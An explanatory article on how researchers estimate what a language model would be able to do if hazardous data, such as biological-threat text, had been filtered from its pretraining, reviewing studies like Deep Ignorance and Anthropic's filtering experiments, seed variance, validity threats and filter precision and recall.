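# Estimating what an AI model could do if specific data had been left out of its training

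## The question, and what an answer must specify

A large language model is a neural network that learns from examples to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, the model processes a very large corpus, mostly web pages along with books, code and scientific papers. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions slightly. Researchers track progress with the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, so a lower loss is better. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller, chosen datasets, for instance to make it follow instructions.

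A model's knowledge comes largely from its pretraining corpus, so a developer who does not want the model to help build biological weapons can try to keep the relevant text out of that corpus. Removing selected text before training is called data filtering. Developers usually do it with keyword lists or with classifiers, which are small models that sort documents into wanted and unwanted. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged whether the filtering had worked.

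The simplest safety claim about filtering is that "this model cannot help with X, because we removed the data on X." Testers can examine the model directly to see whether it can help with X, but showing that the removal is the reason requires a comparison with the model that the same training would have produced with the data left in. Usually nobody has trained that second model, because pretraining at the largest scale costs too much to do twice. In other cases, the filtered model is the one that's missing. A developer who trained on everything and wants to know whether filtering would have prevented a dangerous ability needs to know about the counterfactual model, which is the model that the same training procedure would have produced without the specified data.

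Either half of the claim can be true while the other is false. A small model may fail at a task whether or not its training data covered the subject, in which case the filter did not cause the failure. A filter may also substantially reduce a model's ability and still leave it able to help.

### The effect of removing data

A few symbols make the comparison exact. Let D be the full training set and S the part to remove, so that D∖S is what remains. Let A be the training procedure: the architecture, the learning rate, the length of training and everything else apart from the data. A(D) is then the model that comes out of training on D. Let f be a measure of the capability in question, such as a test score. The effect of removing S is

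E[f(A(D∖S))] − E[f(A(D))]

where E is the average over the random choices made in training. A negative number means that removal lowered the capability. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of any change to a model's training in the same way, as a difference between two averages, and they tie it to one training recipe. The same removal may have a different effect under another recipe.

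O'Brien and colleagues are among the few who have trained both models. They pretrained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), then trained others of the same size on the same number of tokens, using versions of the corpus without text related to biological threats. For f, they used the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test that serves as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, and the test's developers removed sensitive material.

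With the strictest filter, the score on 868 four-option questions fell from 43.0% to 35.4%, an estimated effect of −7.6 points. O'Brien and colleagues also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the researchers check which answer it gives the highest probability. That score fell by 11.9 points, from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is about the level of guessing. Both scores fell, but only the second result supports saying that the filtered model "cannot" answer the questions. Whether WMDP measures danger at all is a separate question.

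### What takes the place of the removed text

The notation D∖S doesn't specify how to make up for the removed text, if at all. A developer can simply train on less text, but the filtered model is then slightly less trained in general, and its score on a biology test may drop partly for that reason. The developer can also train on some of the remaining text twice, or add replacement text R, which changes the comparison to one between D and (D∖S) ∪ R.

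O'Brien and colleagues used two of these. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a final phase of 50 billion tokens. To match the unfiltered model's 550 billion tokens, they trained for slightly more than one full pass through the remaining documents. For another model, they replaced the documents removed from the final phase with ones that the keyword list had flagged but a classifier had then judged harmless, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

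If developers replace the hazardous documents with harmless biology, the result shows what the hazardous documents added beyond ordinary biology. Without that replacement, the result also includes the effect of training on less biology overall. A developer who reports only that "we removed the data" leaves it unclear whether the model's weakness comes partly from this second effect.

### Random variation between training runs

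The averages in the formula are necessary because training involves chance. The initial parameter values and the order of the corpus are random, and a number called the random seed determines both. Changing only the seed produces a somewhat different model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each training run as a single draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing data changes that distribution, so training one model with the data and one without gives only a single draw from each of the two distributions.

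How much this matters depends on the test and the size of the model. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial values. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.2 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with about 10,000 questions, and 0.6 on MMLU, a broad academic exam. On COPA, which has only 100 questions, it was 2.2. All ten models saw the data in the same order, so these figures exclude variation from data order. Madaan and colleagues conclude that in a data ablation, which compares a model trained with some data removed to one trained on everything, the difference should be larger than the spread between seeds.

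Other measurements found variation between training runs that ranged from small to considerably larger. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of tests. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that for models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, changing only the seed can change accuracy by 2 to 4%. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the spread between repeated fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling error, the uncertainty due to the limited number of test questions. Most people quote sampling error as their error bar, but it doesn't measure how much a second training run's result would differ.

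The drops of 7.6 and 11.9 points look reliable. They are several times the seed variation that Madaan and colleagues found on large tests in models of about the same size, and the sampling error on 868 questions is only about 3.3 points either way. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with three other combinations of filters, and each scored at least 6 points below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. But they trained only one model per setting and compared every filtered model with the same unfiltered run. If that run scored unusually high, every estimated effect is too large by the same amount.

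The filtered models' multiple-choice scores lie between 34.0% and 36.8%, too close together to rank the filters. On LAMBADA, a reading test with no particular connection to biology, scores for the filtered and unfiltered models range from 47.1% to 54.1%, and the unfiltered model scores lowest. The change in the mix of text may have helped, or the difference may be partly luck, and one run per setting is not enough to tell.

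A model's average score can also be stable across training seeds while its individual answers vary. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five small sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was largely consistent, with two outliers among the fifty runs. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, settling at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the same holds for larger models, a sound prediction that filtering lowers a score by ten points may still give little idea of whether a particular model will know a particular step in a procedure.

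The spread across training runs also matters for safety, because a developer releases one model, not an average of many. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a small example of a curve fitted to a handful of points, where removing one point hardly changes the average prediction but makes the predictions of different runs vary far more. When removal widens the spread, the released model is more likely to be well above the average. The formula does not capture this because it contains only averages.

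### One particular model, or the average

Suppose that somebody predicts the filtered model's score without training it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of such a prediction into two parts. Write p for the prediction and Y for the score that a real training run on D∖S would give. Then

E[(p − Y)²] = (p − E[Y])² + E[(Y − E[Y])²]

The first term on the right is the reducible error, the distance between the prediction and the true average, which a better method can shrink. The second is the irreducible error, the variance of the score between seeds. It does not contain p, so no prediction method can reduce it. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.6 points, as Madaan and colleagues found on MMLU, even a perfect prediction of the average will typically miss a given run by about 0.6 points.

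Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by asking a different question. They fix the initial values and the order of the data, and ask what this specific model would have been like without S. Every training example has a weight, normally 1, and removing an example means setting its weight to 0. The example keeps its place in the schedule but contributes nothing. Because nothing is left to chance, the irreducible error is zero and the question has one exact answer.

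Both versions of the question come up in practice. A regulator deciding whether to recommend filtering to the whole industry needs to know the average effect across seeds, since future developers will train with other seeds. A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a finished model and wants to know whether certain documents caused it needs an answer for that model alone. A prediction for one seed can't answer the regulator's question, but Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging good single-model predictions over many seeds can.

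### Removing documents and removing a subject

The choice of S probably causes the most confusion, because "the data on X" may mean either a list of documents or everything in the corpus that teaches X.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates these two meanings. The paper is about methods that alter a trained model after the fact, which the field calls unlearning, but its distinction concerns the counterfactual model those methods should aim to match. In the paper's terms, *untraining* a set of documents S means matching A(D∖S), the model trained without those documents. *Unlearning* a subject means matching A(D∖S_full), where S_full is every example of that subject in D, and S may be only a sample of it. Because training is random, the match is between distributions of models. The paper's definition of untraining, adopted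 from earlier work, requires that for every set of possible parameter values, the probabilities that the altered model and a retrained model fall in that set are within a factor e^ε of each other, plus a small allowance δ. If S contains all of S_full, the two aims are the same.

Otherwise they can differ widely, because models generalise. A model that never saw a document may still answer questions about its contents correctly if it learned the same thing elsewhere. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes from which two circles and a star are removed. The retrained model still gets the removed circles right because many other circles remain, but it gets the removed star wrong because few stars remain. Successful untraining reproduces both results.

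They make the point precise with a memorisation score from earlier work by Feldman. For a training example x, the score is the probability that a model trained with x gets x right, minus the probability that a model trained without x gets it right. Suppose a fact about a virus appears in thousands of papers, reviews and lecture notes. Each document then scores close to zero. A developer could remove a hundred of them, truthfully report that they are gone, and end up with practically the same model. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude more generally that when S holds only examples with very low scores, the right way to untrain it is to leave the model unchanged, although unlearning the subject would still take a large change.

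The information also need not be in any single document. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes observed information, which appears explicitly in the training data, from latent information, which doesn't appear there but which a model can derive from the data. The two combine to form what the paper calls higher-order concepts, which include skills and capabilities. Safety claims are nearly always about capabilities, but filters act on observed information.

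In practice, S is whatever the filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues aimed all their filters at the same subject, but the strictest removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, while the most lenient, which sent keyword matches to a classifier with a high threshold, removed 0.9%. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that nobody may be able to list S_full for a real corpus. They also exclude from their definition abilities such as edge detection in images, which can arise from so many different training examples that no particular subset is the natural one to remove. Facts about a named pathogen seem to fit the definition reasonably well, but the ability to work out why a laboratory procedure failed may be closer to edge detection. If so, "the model without the data" has no clear meaning for that ability.

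### Four ways for an estimate to go wrong

At the largest scale, training many models with and without S takes too much compute, so every estimate comes from a method that uses less. König and colleagues argue that each saving in compute adds an assumption, sometimes one that nobody can test. They sort these assumptions using four kinds of validity borrowed from the social sciences.

*Statistical validity* is about whether noise could explain a measured difference. Suppose a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data scores 2 points lower on WMDP than one trained on all the data, with one run of each. According to Allen-Zhu's figures, changing the random seed alone could produce that gap.

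*Internal validity* is the extent to which a measured difference can be attributed to the change in training data. A published model from a developer that filters out biological-threat data might do worse on WMDP than one from a developer that does not. But the two models will also differ in size, architecture, release date and the rest of their training data, and any of these could explain the gap. Comparing more published models would not help if developers that filter also tend to make other choices in common. A controlled experiment that changes only the data avoids the problem.

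The existing controlled experiments, however, use models much smaller than the ones people worry about, so their *external validity* is uncertain. The effect that O'Brien and colleagues measured is real for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens, but a far larger model might work out more of the missing material from what remains. Small models alone cannot show whether an effect holds at a larger scale, and König and colleagues note that somebody has to check it there.

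*Construct validity* means that the experiment changes and measures the right things. To find out what a set of virology papers contributes, a researcher might fine-tune a finished model on them and record the gain, which takes much less compute than pretraining with and without them. But fine-tuning usually repeats a small dataset several times at the end of training, whereas in pretraining a model is typically trained on a document once and may soon forget it. König and colleagues describe this mismatch in privacy research, where fine-tuning experiments overestimate how much a model reveals about its training data. The virology experiment could overstate the papers' contribution in the same way. WMDP has a different construct problem, since its test score stands in for the ability to do harm, but König and colleagues set such problems aside because they would remain even if someone ran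 the ideal experiment.

Methods that need less compute have different weaknesses. Using small models mainly threatens external validity, while comparisons of published models are weakest on internal validity. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a training example were given slightly more or less weight. This is a milder change than removing the example, and the estimate relies on strong mathematical assumptions, so both construct and statistical validity are in question. A study that combines two shortcuts, such as using a small model and substituting fine-tuning for retraining, has the weaknesses of both.

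## Training again without the data

If researchers train a second model from scratch on filtered data, they can test it directly instead of extrapolating from a smaller model or estimating the effect of a removal. But this is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, and their models are far smaller than the leading ones. Large companies can afford it, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits discourage them from publishing details of their training. In August 2025, the month *Deep Ignorance* appeared, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, nevertheless published its own comparison of models trained with and without text on weapons of mass destruction.

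### The filters in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 papers on subjects related to biological threats and 66,360 on general biology, which the developers of WMDP had released with the test. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to search 15,231 of the threat-related papers for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The model then checked that each term on its own pointed to biological risk. Finally, the researchers kept only the terms for which threat-related papers accounted for at least 40% of occurrences.

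The final list has 6,178 terms. Some name dangerous groups of viruses, such as the filoviruses. Others are common biology terms, including "bioinformatics" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories routinely use to copy DNA.

The strong filter, the strictest one, drops any document with at least two of these terms. It removes about 98% of the threat-related papers, but also a lot of harmless biology.

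The weak filter is identical in the main phase. In the final phase it adds a classifier, ModernBERT-Large, which checks the documents that the keyword list has flagged. The researchers fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the threat-related examples were scientific papers, but a web corpus may contain the same information in other forms, so they also had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. The classifier estimates the probability that a document is threat-related, and the filter removes anything above 0.0105. This threshold is cautious, since the filter removes even a document rated 98% likely to be harmless. Adding the classifier nearly halved the removals in the final phase, from 9.4% to 5.0% of documents. Using it in both phases, as the researchers did for another model, added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

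All the models had the same settings apart from the data. The main phase used 500 billion tokens, in about 410 million documents, from an English web corpus called DCLM. Half of the final 50 billion tokens were also web pages, and the rest came from academic papers, Wikipedia and collections of questions and instructions. The researchers included more scientific text than usual to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP score, and they trained until that model passed 50%. This made the experiment more sensitive, because filtering could lower the score only if the unfiltered model had learned something about the subject.

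If the removed documents were of average length, the strong-filter model had to train twice on about 9% of the remaining main-phase text to match the unfiltered model's token count. The true share is probably higher, since longer documents are more likely to contain two listed terms.

### Scores before any further fine-tuning

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the unfiltered model and the two main filtered models. PIQA, like HellaSwag, tests everyday reasoning.

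| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all 1,273 questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| 405 questions that other models answered from the options alone | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| 1,076 questions, options not shown together | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
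| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |

The strong filter lowered the score by 12.9 points on the complete biology test, but by only 7.6 points on the 868 harder questions. The difference comes from questions that can be answered from the options alone. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the answer options without the question, all three picked the right option in 405 cases. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full test.

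The filter had its largest effect on these 405 questions, which is odd if they require no biology. Presumably a model needs some familiarity with the subject to notice which option sounds right. If so, the questions do measure a vague knowledge of biology, and leaving them out makes the test harder as well as cleaner.

Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the score gap between the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model. The filters might have removed exam-style text, giving the filtered models less practice with the format, so the researchers fine-tuned both models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both models' scores on the 868 questions rose by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points.

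The filters lowered scores on general tests only slightly. The largest drop was 1.7 points on MMLU, with the strong filter. Madaan and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds on MMLU, which implies that two runs of the same training recipe would typically differ by about 0.85 points. The 1.7-point drop could therefore be a real but small loss. Some loss is expected because MMLU includes virology and medical genetics. The model trained with the weak filter scored practically the same on MMLU as the unfiltered model.

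### Anthropic's paired models

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, targeted the wider subject of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of training examples. New text therefore replaced the removed text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues mostly repeated what remained.

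The researchers tried six methods of finding harmful documents:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with a written description of harmful content
- a comparison between an ordinary model and one fine-tuned on harmful documents, which flags a text if the specialised model predicts it much better
- the same comparison, but with harmful documents in the specialised model's prompt instead of fine-tuning
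- a very cheap classifier based on pairs of neighbouring words
- a list of names connected with such weapons, which flags documents where the names are frequent

They tested all but the last on documents that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for the purpose. They measured the F1 score, which reaches its maximum of 1 when a classifier flags every harmful document and nothing else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small model to scan it, either alone or together with the list of names or the prompted classifier.

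Good F1 scores did not guarantee good results in pretraining. Adding the list of names brought no consistent benefit. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step produced models with slightly *higher* WMDP scores than models trained on all the data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones they used to compare the classifiers. Random variation between training runs could also produce a rise or fall this small.

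The researchers chose the small fine-tuned model alone. At their preferred threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 ± 0.4% to 30.8 ± 0.4%, with no significant loss on general knowledge, ordinary science, code or prose. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the points above the 25% that guessing would earn on four-option questions:

33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance without the filter

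30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance with the filter

(8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

If the two ± 0.4 figures are independent standard errors, the drop of 2.9 points has a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.6. The uncertainty of the percentage is larger because the points above chance are few:

(5.8 / 8.7) × √((0.4 / 5.8)² + (0.4 / 8.7)²) ≈ 0.055

So the reduction is about 33%, give or take 6 percentage points, and the 95% range is roughly 22% to 44%. These figures clearly show that the filter had an effect, but not whether it removed a quarter or two-fifths of the measured knowledge.

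The true uncertainty is probably larger than the stated ± 0.4 points. WMDP has 3,668 questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Even if all of them were used, an accuracy of about one third on a single pass would have a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, twice the stated figure. The ± 0.4 may therefore average over several passes, or leave out the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. It may not cover variation between training runs either, since Chen and colleagues do not mention repeating a pair with different seeds. They also chose the filter and the threshold after comparing results, and picking the most favourable of several noisy results tends to exaggerate an effect.

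### A baseline close to guessing

The unfiltered model in Anthropic's study knew little to begin with. If a model either knows an answer or guesses among the four options, an accuracy of 33.7% means that it knows about 12% of the answers. After filtering, the figure is about 8%, so the 33% reduction is a loss of about 4 answers in every 100 questions.

This model scores below the 46% that always picking the longest option gets on the biology questions, so it is of little help in judging how filtering would affect a dangerous model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 78% to 86% for four recent open models, well above the 52.8% of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model.

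Most of the knowledge that matters for safety lies between 34% and 86%, and a weak model has hardly begun to acquire it. The few answers it does know are probably the ones that appear most often in ordinary text. A stronger model also learns rarer facts. Some of these may appear only in the removed documents, which would make filtering more effective, but the model may work out others from the remaining text, which would make filtering less effective. A study that starts at 33.7% can't show which effect is larger.

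Rathi and Radford (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They could not train models large enough to show a measurable dangerous ability, so they removed medical data instead, because smaller models can do reasonably well at medicine. Even then, only their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, did well enough on medical exams for a comparison.

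### Why the two effects differ in size

The drops of 12.9 points in *Deep Ignorance* and 2.9 in Anthropic's study are much closer when both are expressed as a share of the points above chance. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* took the full biology score from 27.8 points above chance to 14.9, a reduction of 46%, compared with 33% in Anthropic's study. Sampling error on 1,273 questions gives the 46% an uncertainty of about 6 percentage points, the same as for the 33%, so the two proportions may not differ at all.

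If they do differ, several reasons are plausible. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and discarded more than 8% of all documents. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that left the other test scores intact, but did not report what share of the corpus it removed. They also describe the size of their models only as "medium".

The filters also differ in how closely they fit the test. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from a collection that includes the papers behind some of the WMDP questions, so their filter was unusually well aimed at the knowledge the test measures. A developer who wants to remove real hazards has no such list of sources for the questions an attacker might ask, so the 46% is probably optimistic. Anthropic's filter covered a wider range of weapons, and WMDP has no questions on some of what it removed, such as text on nuclear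 weapons. If the researchers used the whole test, more than half of the questions were about cybersecurity, which the filter did not target. Those questions would dilute any effect on biology and chemistry.

Chen and colleagues also report only the ordinary multiple-choice version of the test, on which models can gain points by comparing options. They don't report an equivalent of the stricter version on which the strong-filter model's score fell to chance.

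### Retraining on other subjects in 2026

Later experiments have removed training data on medicine, a programming language and viral proteins. They also found large losses in ability that were mostly limited to the removed subjects, and their results depended less on a single test.

Rathi and Radford compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical words and phrases within them. With either method, their 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on an Indian medical entrance exam and on questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Scores on mathematics, other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall. The methods differed when the models had to write their own answers to common health questions. Removing words and phrases made correct answers at least ten times rarer than for the unfiltered model, as graded by another language model, and removing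 whole documents reduced them less. A multiple-choice score can't fall further once it reaches chance, so two models with the same score may still differ in ability.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested how removing data affects a practical skill, programming in the language Rust. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on ordinary text and the other on text from which they had removed all but 3% of the material on Rust. They compared the models at the same loss on unrelated text, so that neither was better trained in general. The filtered model correctly predicted 52% of Rust terms, against 76% for the unfiltered model. On 212 small programming tasks, 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, meaning that they were valid enough for a computer to translate into a program, against 45% for the unfiltered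 model. Filtering substantially reduced a usable skill, but the model could still write some valid Rust, because of the remaining 3%, Rust's similarities with other programming languages, or both.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, with and without viral proteins. Such models can predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which is useful in medicine but could also help someone alter a virus. The team scored the predictions by correlating the predicted ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124 and hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins.

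That average hides large differences between virus families. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, although the filter had removed proteins from both. The model trained on unfiltered data was especially good at retroviruses, so its correlation there had further to fall. A single WMDP score could hide similar differences, because it averages over topics that range from the history of bioterrorism to methods for modifying viruses.

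Maiwald and colleagues also varied how much data they removed. In a 650-million-parameter model, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data) raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the data) raised it by 0.161. The broader filter removed 42 times as much data but had only 1.6 times the effect. The share of a corpus removed is therefore a poor guide to how much the removal affects the model.

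Each of these experiments removed a body of knowledge, or a skill that depends on one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Results on virology or Rust therefore don't carry over to behaviours such as a tendency to deceive users.

### Controls, repeated runs and longer training

Retraining gives strong evidence that the change in data caused the loss, but it shows less clearly which property of the removed data was responsible. One useful control is to remove the same amount of text at random. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) includes this control in a study of facts in Persian, and accuracy hardly changed as long as the evidence for the facts stayed in the data. O'Brien and colleagues didn't include it, but scores on general tests stayed stable,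 so losing text alone is unlikely to have caused the fall on WMDP. A more informative control would remove an equal amount of harmless biology text, to show how much of the fall comes from having less biology overall.

The main weakness of the existing studies is the small number of runs. O'Brien and colleagues trained only one model per setting, as did Maiwald and colleagues, who name this as a limitation. The reason is the cost of training. One run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, or around $62,000 at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Two more seeds each for the unfiltered model and the strong filter would have cost about $250,000, more than half the value of the whole contract.

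Two of the 2026 studies repeated some runs. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained filtered models mainly as a standard of comparison for a method that needs less compute. They used three seeds for every model below 2 billion parameters, but only one for larger models. They measured what percentage of its training the unfiltered model had completed when it reached the filtered model's loss. In one experiment with 800-million-parameter models, half of the documents had no subject label and so escaped the filter. The figure for the removed subjects was 85%, with a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 1 percentage point, so the choice of seed made very little difference.

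Random seeds mattered more in an experiment by Marosi and Antal on knowledge of capital cities. The researchers left the text as it was but trained 7-billion-parameter models on only 30% of the places where it gave a country's capital. They then measured how much this lowered the models' probability of naming the right capital. The measured effect differed by 0.31 on a log-odds scale between two seeds, which also changed the order of the data. For a model that would otherwise give the right answer a probability of 50%, that is about 8 percentage points. Loss varies less between runs than knowledge of a particular set of facts, perhaps because it averages over many words. Dangerous knowledge is often closer to a particular set of facts, so one retrained model is weak evidence about which specific facts the next one will lack.

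The results also depend on when training stops. O'Brien and colleagues stopped once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on WMDP, and they acknowledge that their models are weaker than other open models of similar size. In the protein study, the gap in loss between the filtered and unfiltered 650-million-parameter models was still growing when training ended. Those models had trained for less than a third as many steps as the original version of the model, and Maiwald and colleagues expect that longer training would produce a larger effect.

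A filtered model can still improve while the gap grows. Marosi and Antal trained chess models on only 10% of the moves that players made when their king was in check. These models learned to respond to check, but when they reached a given level of skill at it, they were better at predicting other moves than models trained on all the moves had been at that level. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability. If the same holds for biology, further training might have raised the scores of both models in *Deep Ignorance*, and the filtered model might eventually have reached the unfiltered model's final score of 52.8%. Nobody has continued those runs or repeated the comparison with a model as large as the ones that developers now release.

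## Data the filter misses, and what can be inferred from the rest

A developer can filter the training data and still leave some of the targeted material in it, because the text S that a filter removes is rarely all of S_full, the complete set of examples on the subject. The resulting model, A(D∖S), may have learned from hazardous text that the filter missed. It may also have inferred some of the removed information from text that nobody would call hazardous, and a more accurate filter would not prevent that.

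### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe a filter's errors. *Recall* is the share of the hazardous documents that the filter removes, and *precision* is the share of the removed documents that are actually hazardous. Poor recall leaves hazardous text in the corpus, while poor precision throws away harmless text. Developers can usually trade one for the other by moving the classifier's threshold. In the extreme case, a filter that deletes the whole corpus has a recall of 100%. The F1 score that Chen and colleagues used to compare classifiers combines the two:

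F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses figures from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) to illustrate the difficulty of achieving both high precision and high recall. It cites a precision of 44% at a recall of 98% (an F1 score of 0.61). It attributes these figures to a classifier, but *Deep Ignorance* reports them for the keyword list. The test set had 30,330 documents, 10,809 of them threat-related. The figures imply that the list flagged about 10,600 of the threat-related documents and about 13,500 of the 19,521 harmless ones.

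The test set included 7,664 ordinary web documents, but the researchers picked these from documents the keyword list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. The 98% recall therefore comes from scientific papers in the collection that supplied the keywords, and from rewritten versions of such papers. A forum post that explains a technique in everyday words might contain none of the listed terms, and the test does not estimate how much text like that stayed in the corpus.

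The researchers had a language model label about 75,000 flagged web documents, which allows an estimate of precision on the web. The model judged only about 11% of them to be threat-related. If these are typical of what the list flags, then roughly eight out of nine web documents that the strictest filter removed were harmless. Precision is lower on the web than in the test set because hazardous text is rarer there, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. Since the list flagged 8.4% of the main corpus, the same figures suggest that the hazardous documents it caught made up about 1% of that corpus.

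A constructed example shows what 98% recall would leave behind. Suppose that 0.5% of a corpus of 500 billion tokens is hazardous:

0.005 × 500 billion = 2.5 billion hazardous tokens

0.02 × 2.5 billion = 50 million hazardous tokens left after filtering

The 24,453 threat-related papers behind the keyword list total about 150 million tokens, so 50 million tokens is as much text as 8,000 of those papers. A recall of 90% would leave 250 million hazardous tokens, and a recall of 99.9% would leave 2.5 million, or about 400 papers. The amount left also grows with the corpus, so with the same recall and share of hazardous text, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would still contain 1.5 billion hazardous tokens after filtering.

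These totals don't show what the remaining text is about. Fifty million tokens of news reports on past outbreaks would probably matter little, but a single complete laboratory protocol might matter a lot. Recall gives every document equal weight. A developer would need to know recall for the most dangerous documents, which are hard to collect for a test because they are rare and sensitive.

### How much difference the missed text makes

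Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of text that a filter misses, using a corpus where they knew the correct label of every document. They had a language model translate a collection of simple children's stories in English into Spanish, which gave them 466 million tokens of English and 718 million of Spanish. To test how well filtering could keep a model from learning Spanish, they simulated filters that missed different shares of the Spanish stories, trained a 64-million-parameter model on what each filter left, and measured its loss on new Spanish stories.

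With a perfect filter, the loss on Spanish was high. It dropped quickly once the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, so the model was learning Spanish from the stories that slipped through. This sensitivity is the main argument for gradient routing, a training method that tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does.

The experiment probably overstates the problem for rare technical facts. A filter that misses 1% of the Spanish leaves about 7 million tokens, which make up 1.5% of the filtered corpus. In the constructed example above, the missed text is only 0.01% of the corpus. Spanish is also unusually easy to learn from a small sample, because the same common words and grammar recur in every story. A random 1% of the virology literature would teach a model the vocabulary of virology but omit most individual findings. On the other hand, a far larger model would need fewer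 examples than the experiment's 64-million-parameter model.

Shilov and colleagues also filtered biology from English Wikipedia, where some of it naturally appears in articles on other topics and so escapes the filter. A narrow filter removed only the articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier put under biology, 3.7% of the tokens. A broad filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment, many of which contain some biology. The researchers trained 254-million-parameter models on each version and averaged the results over three runs. With the narrow filter, the final loss on biology matched what an unfiltered model would reach with about 5% of its training compute. With the broad filter, the figure was about 4%.

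So in this case the biology scattered through neighbouring articles made little difference. But the broad filter, which removed those articles, set the model back on medicine, chemistry and the environment as much as losing 67% of its training compute would have, compared with 7% for the narrow filter. The contrast with the Spanish stories suggests that the kind of text a filter misses matters as much as the amount. A model learns less biology from passing mentions in an article on mining than it would from whole articles on biology.

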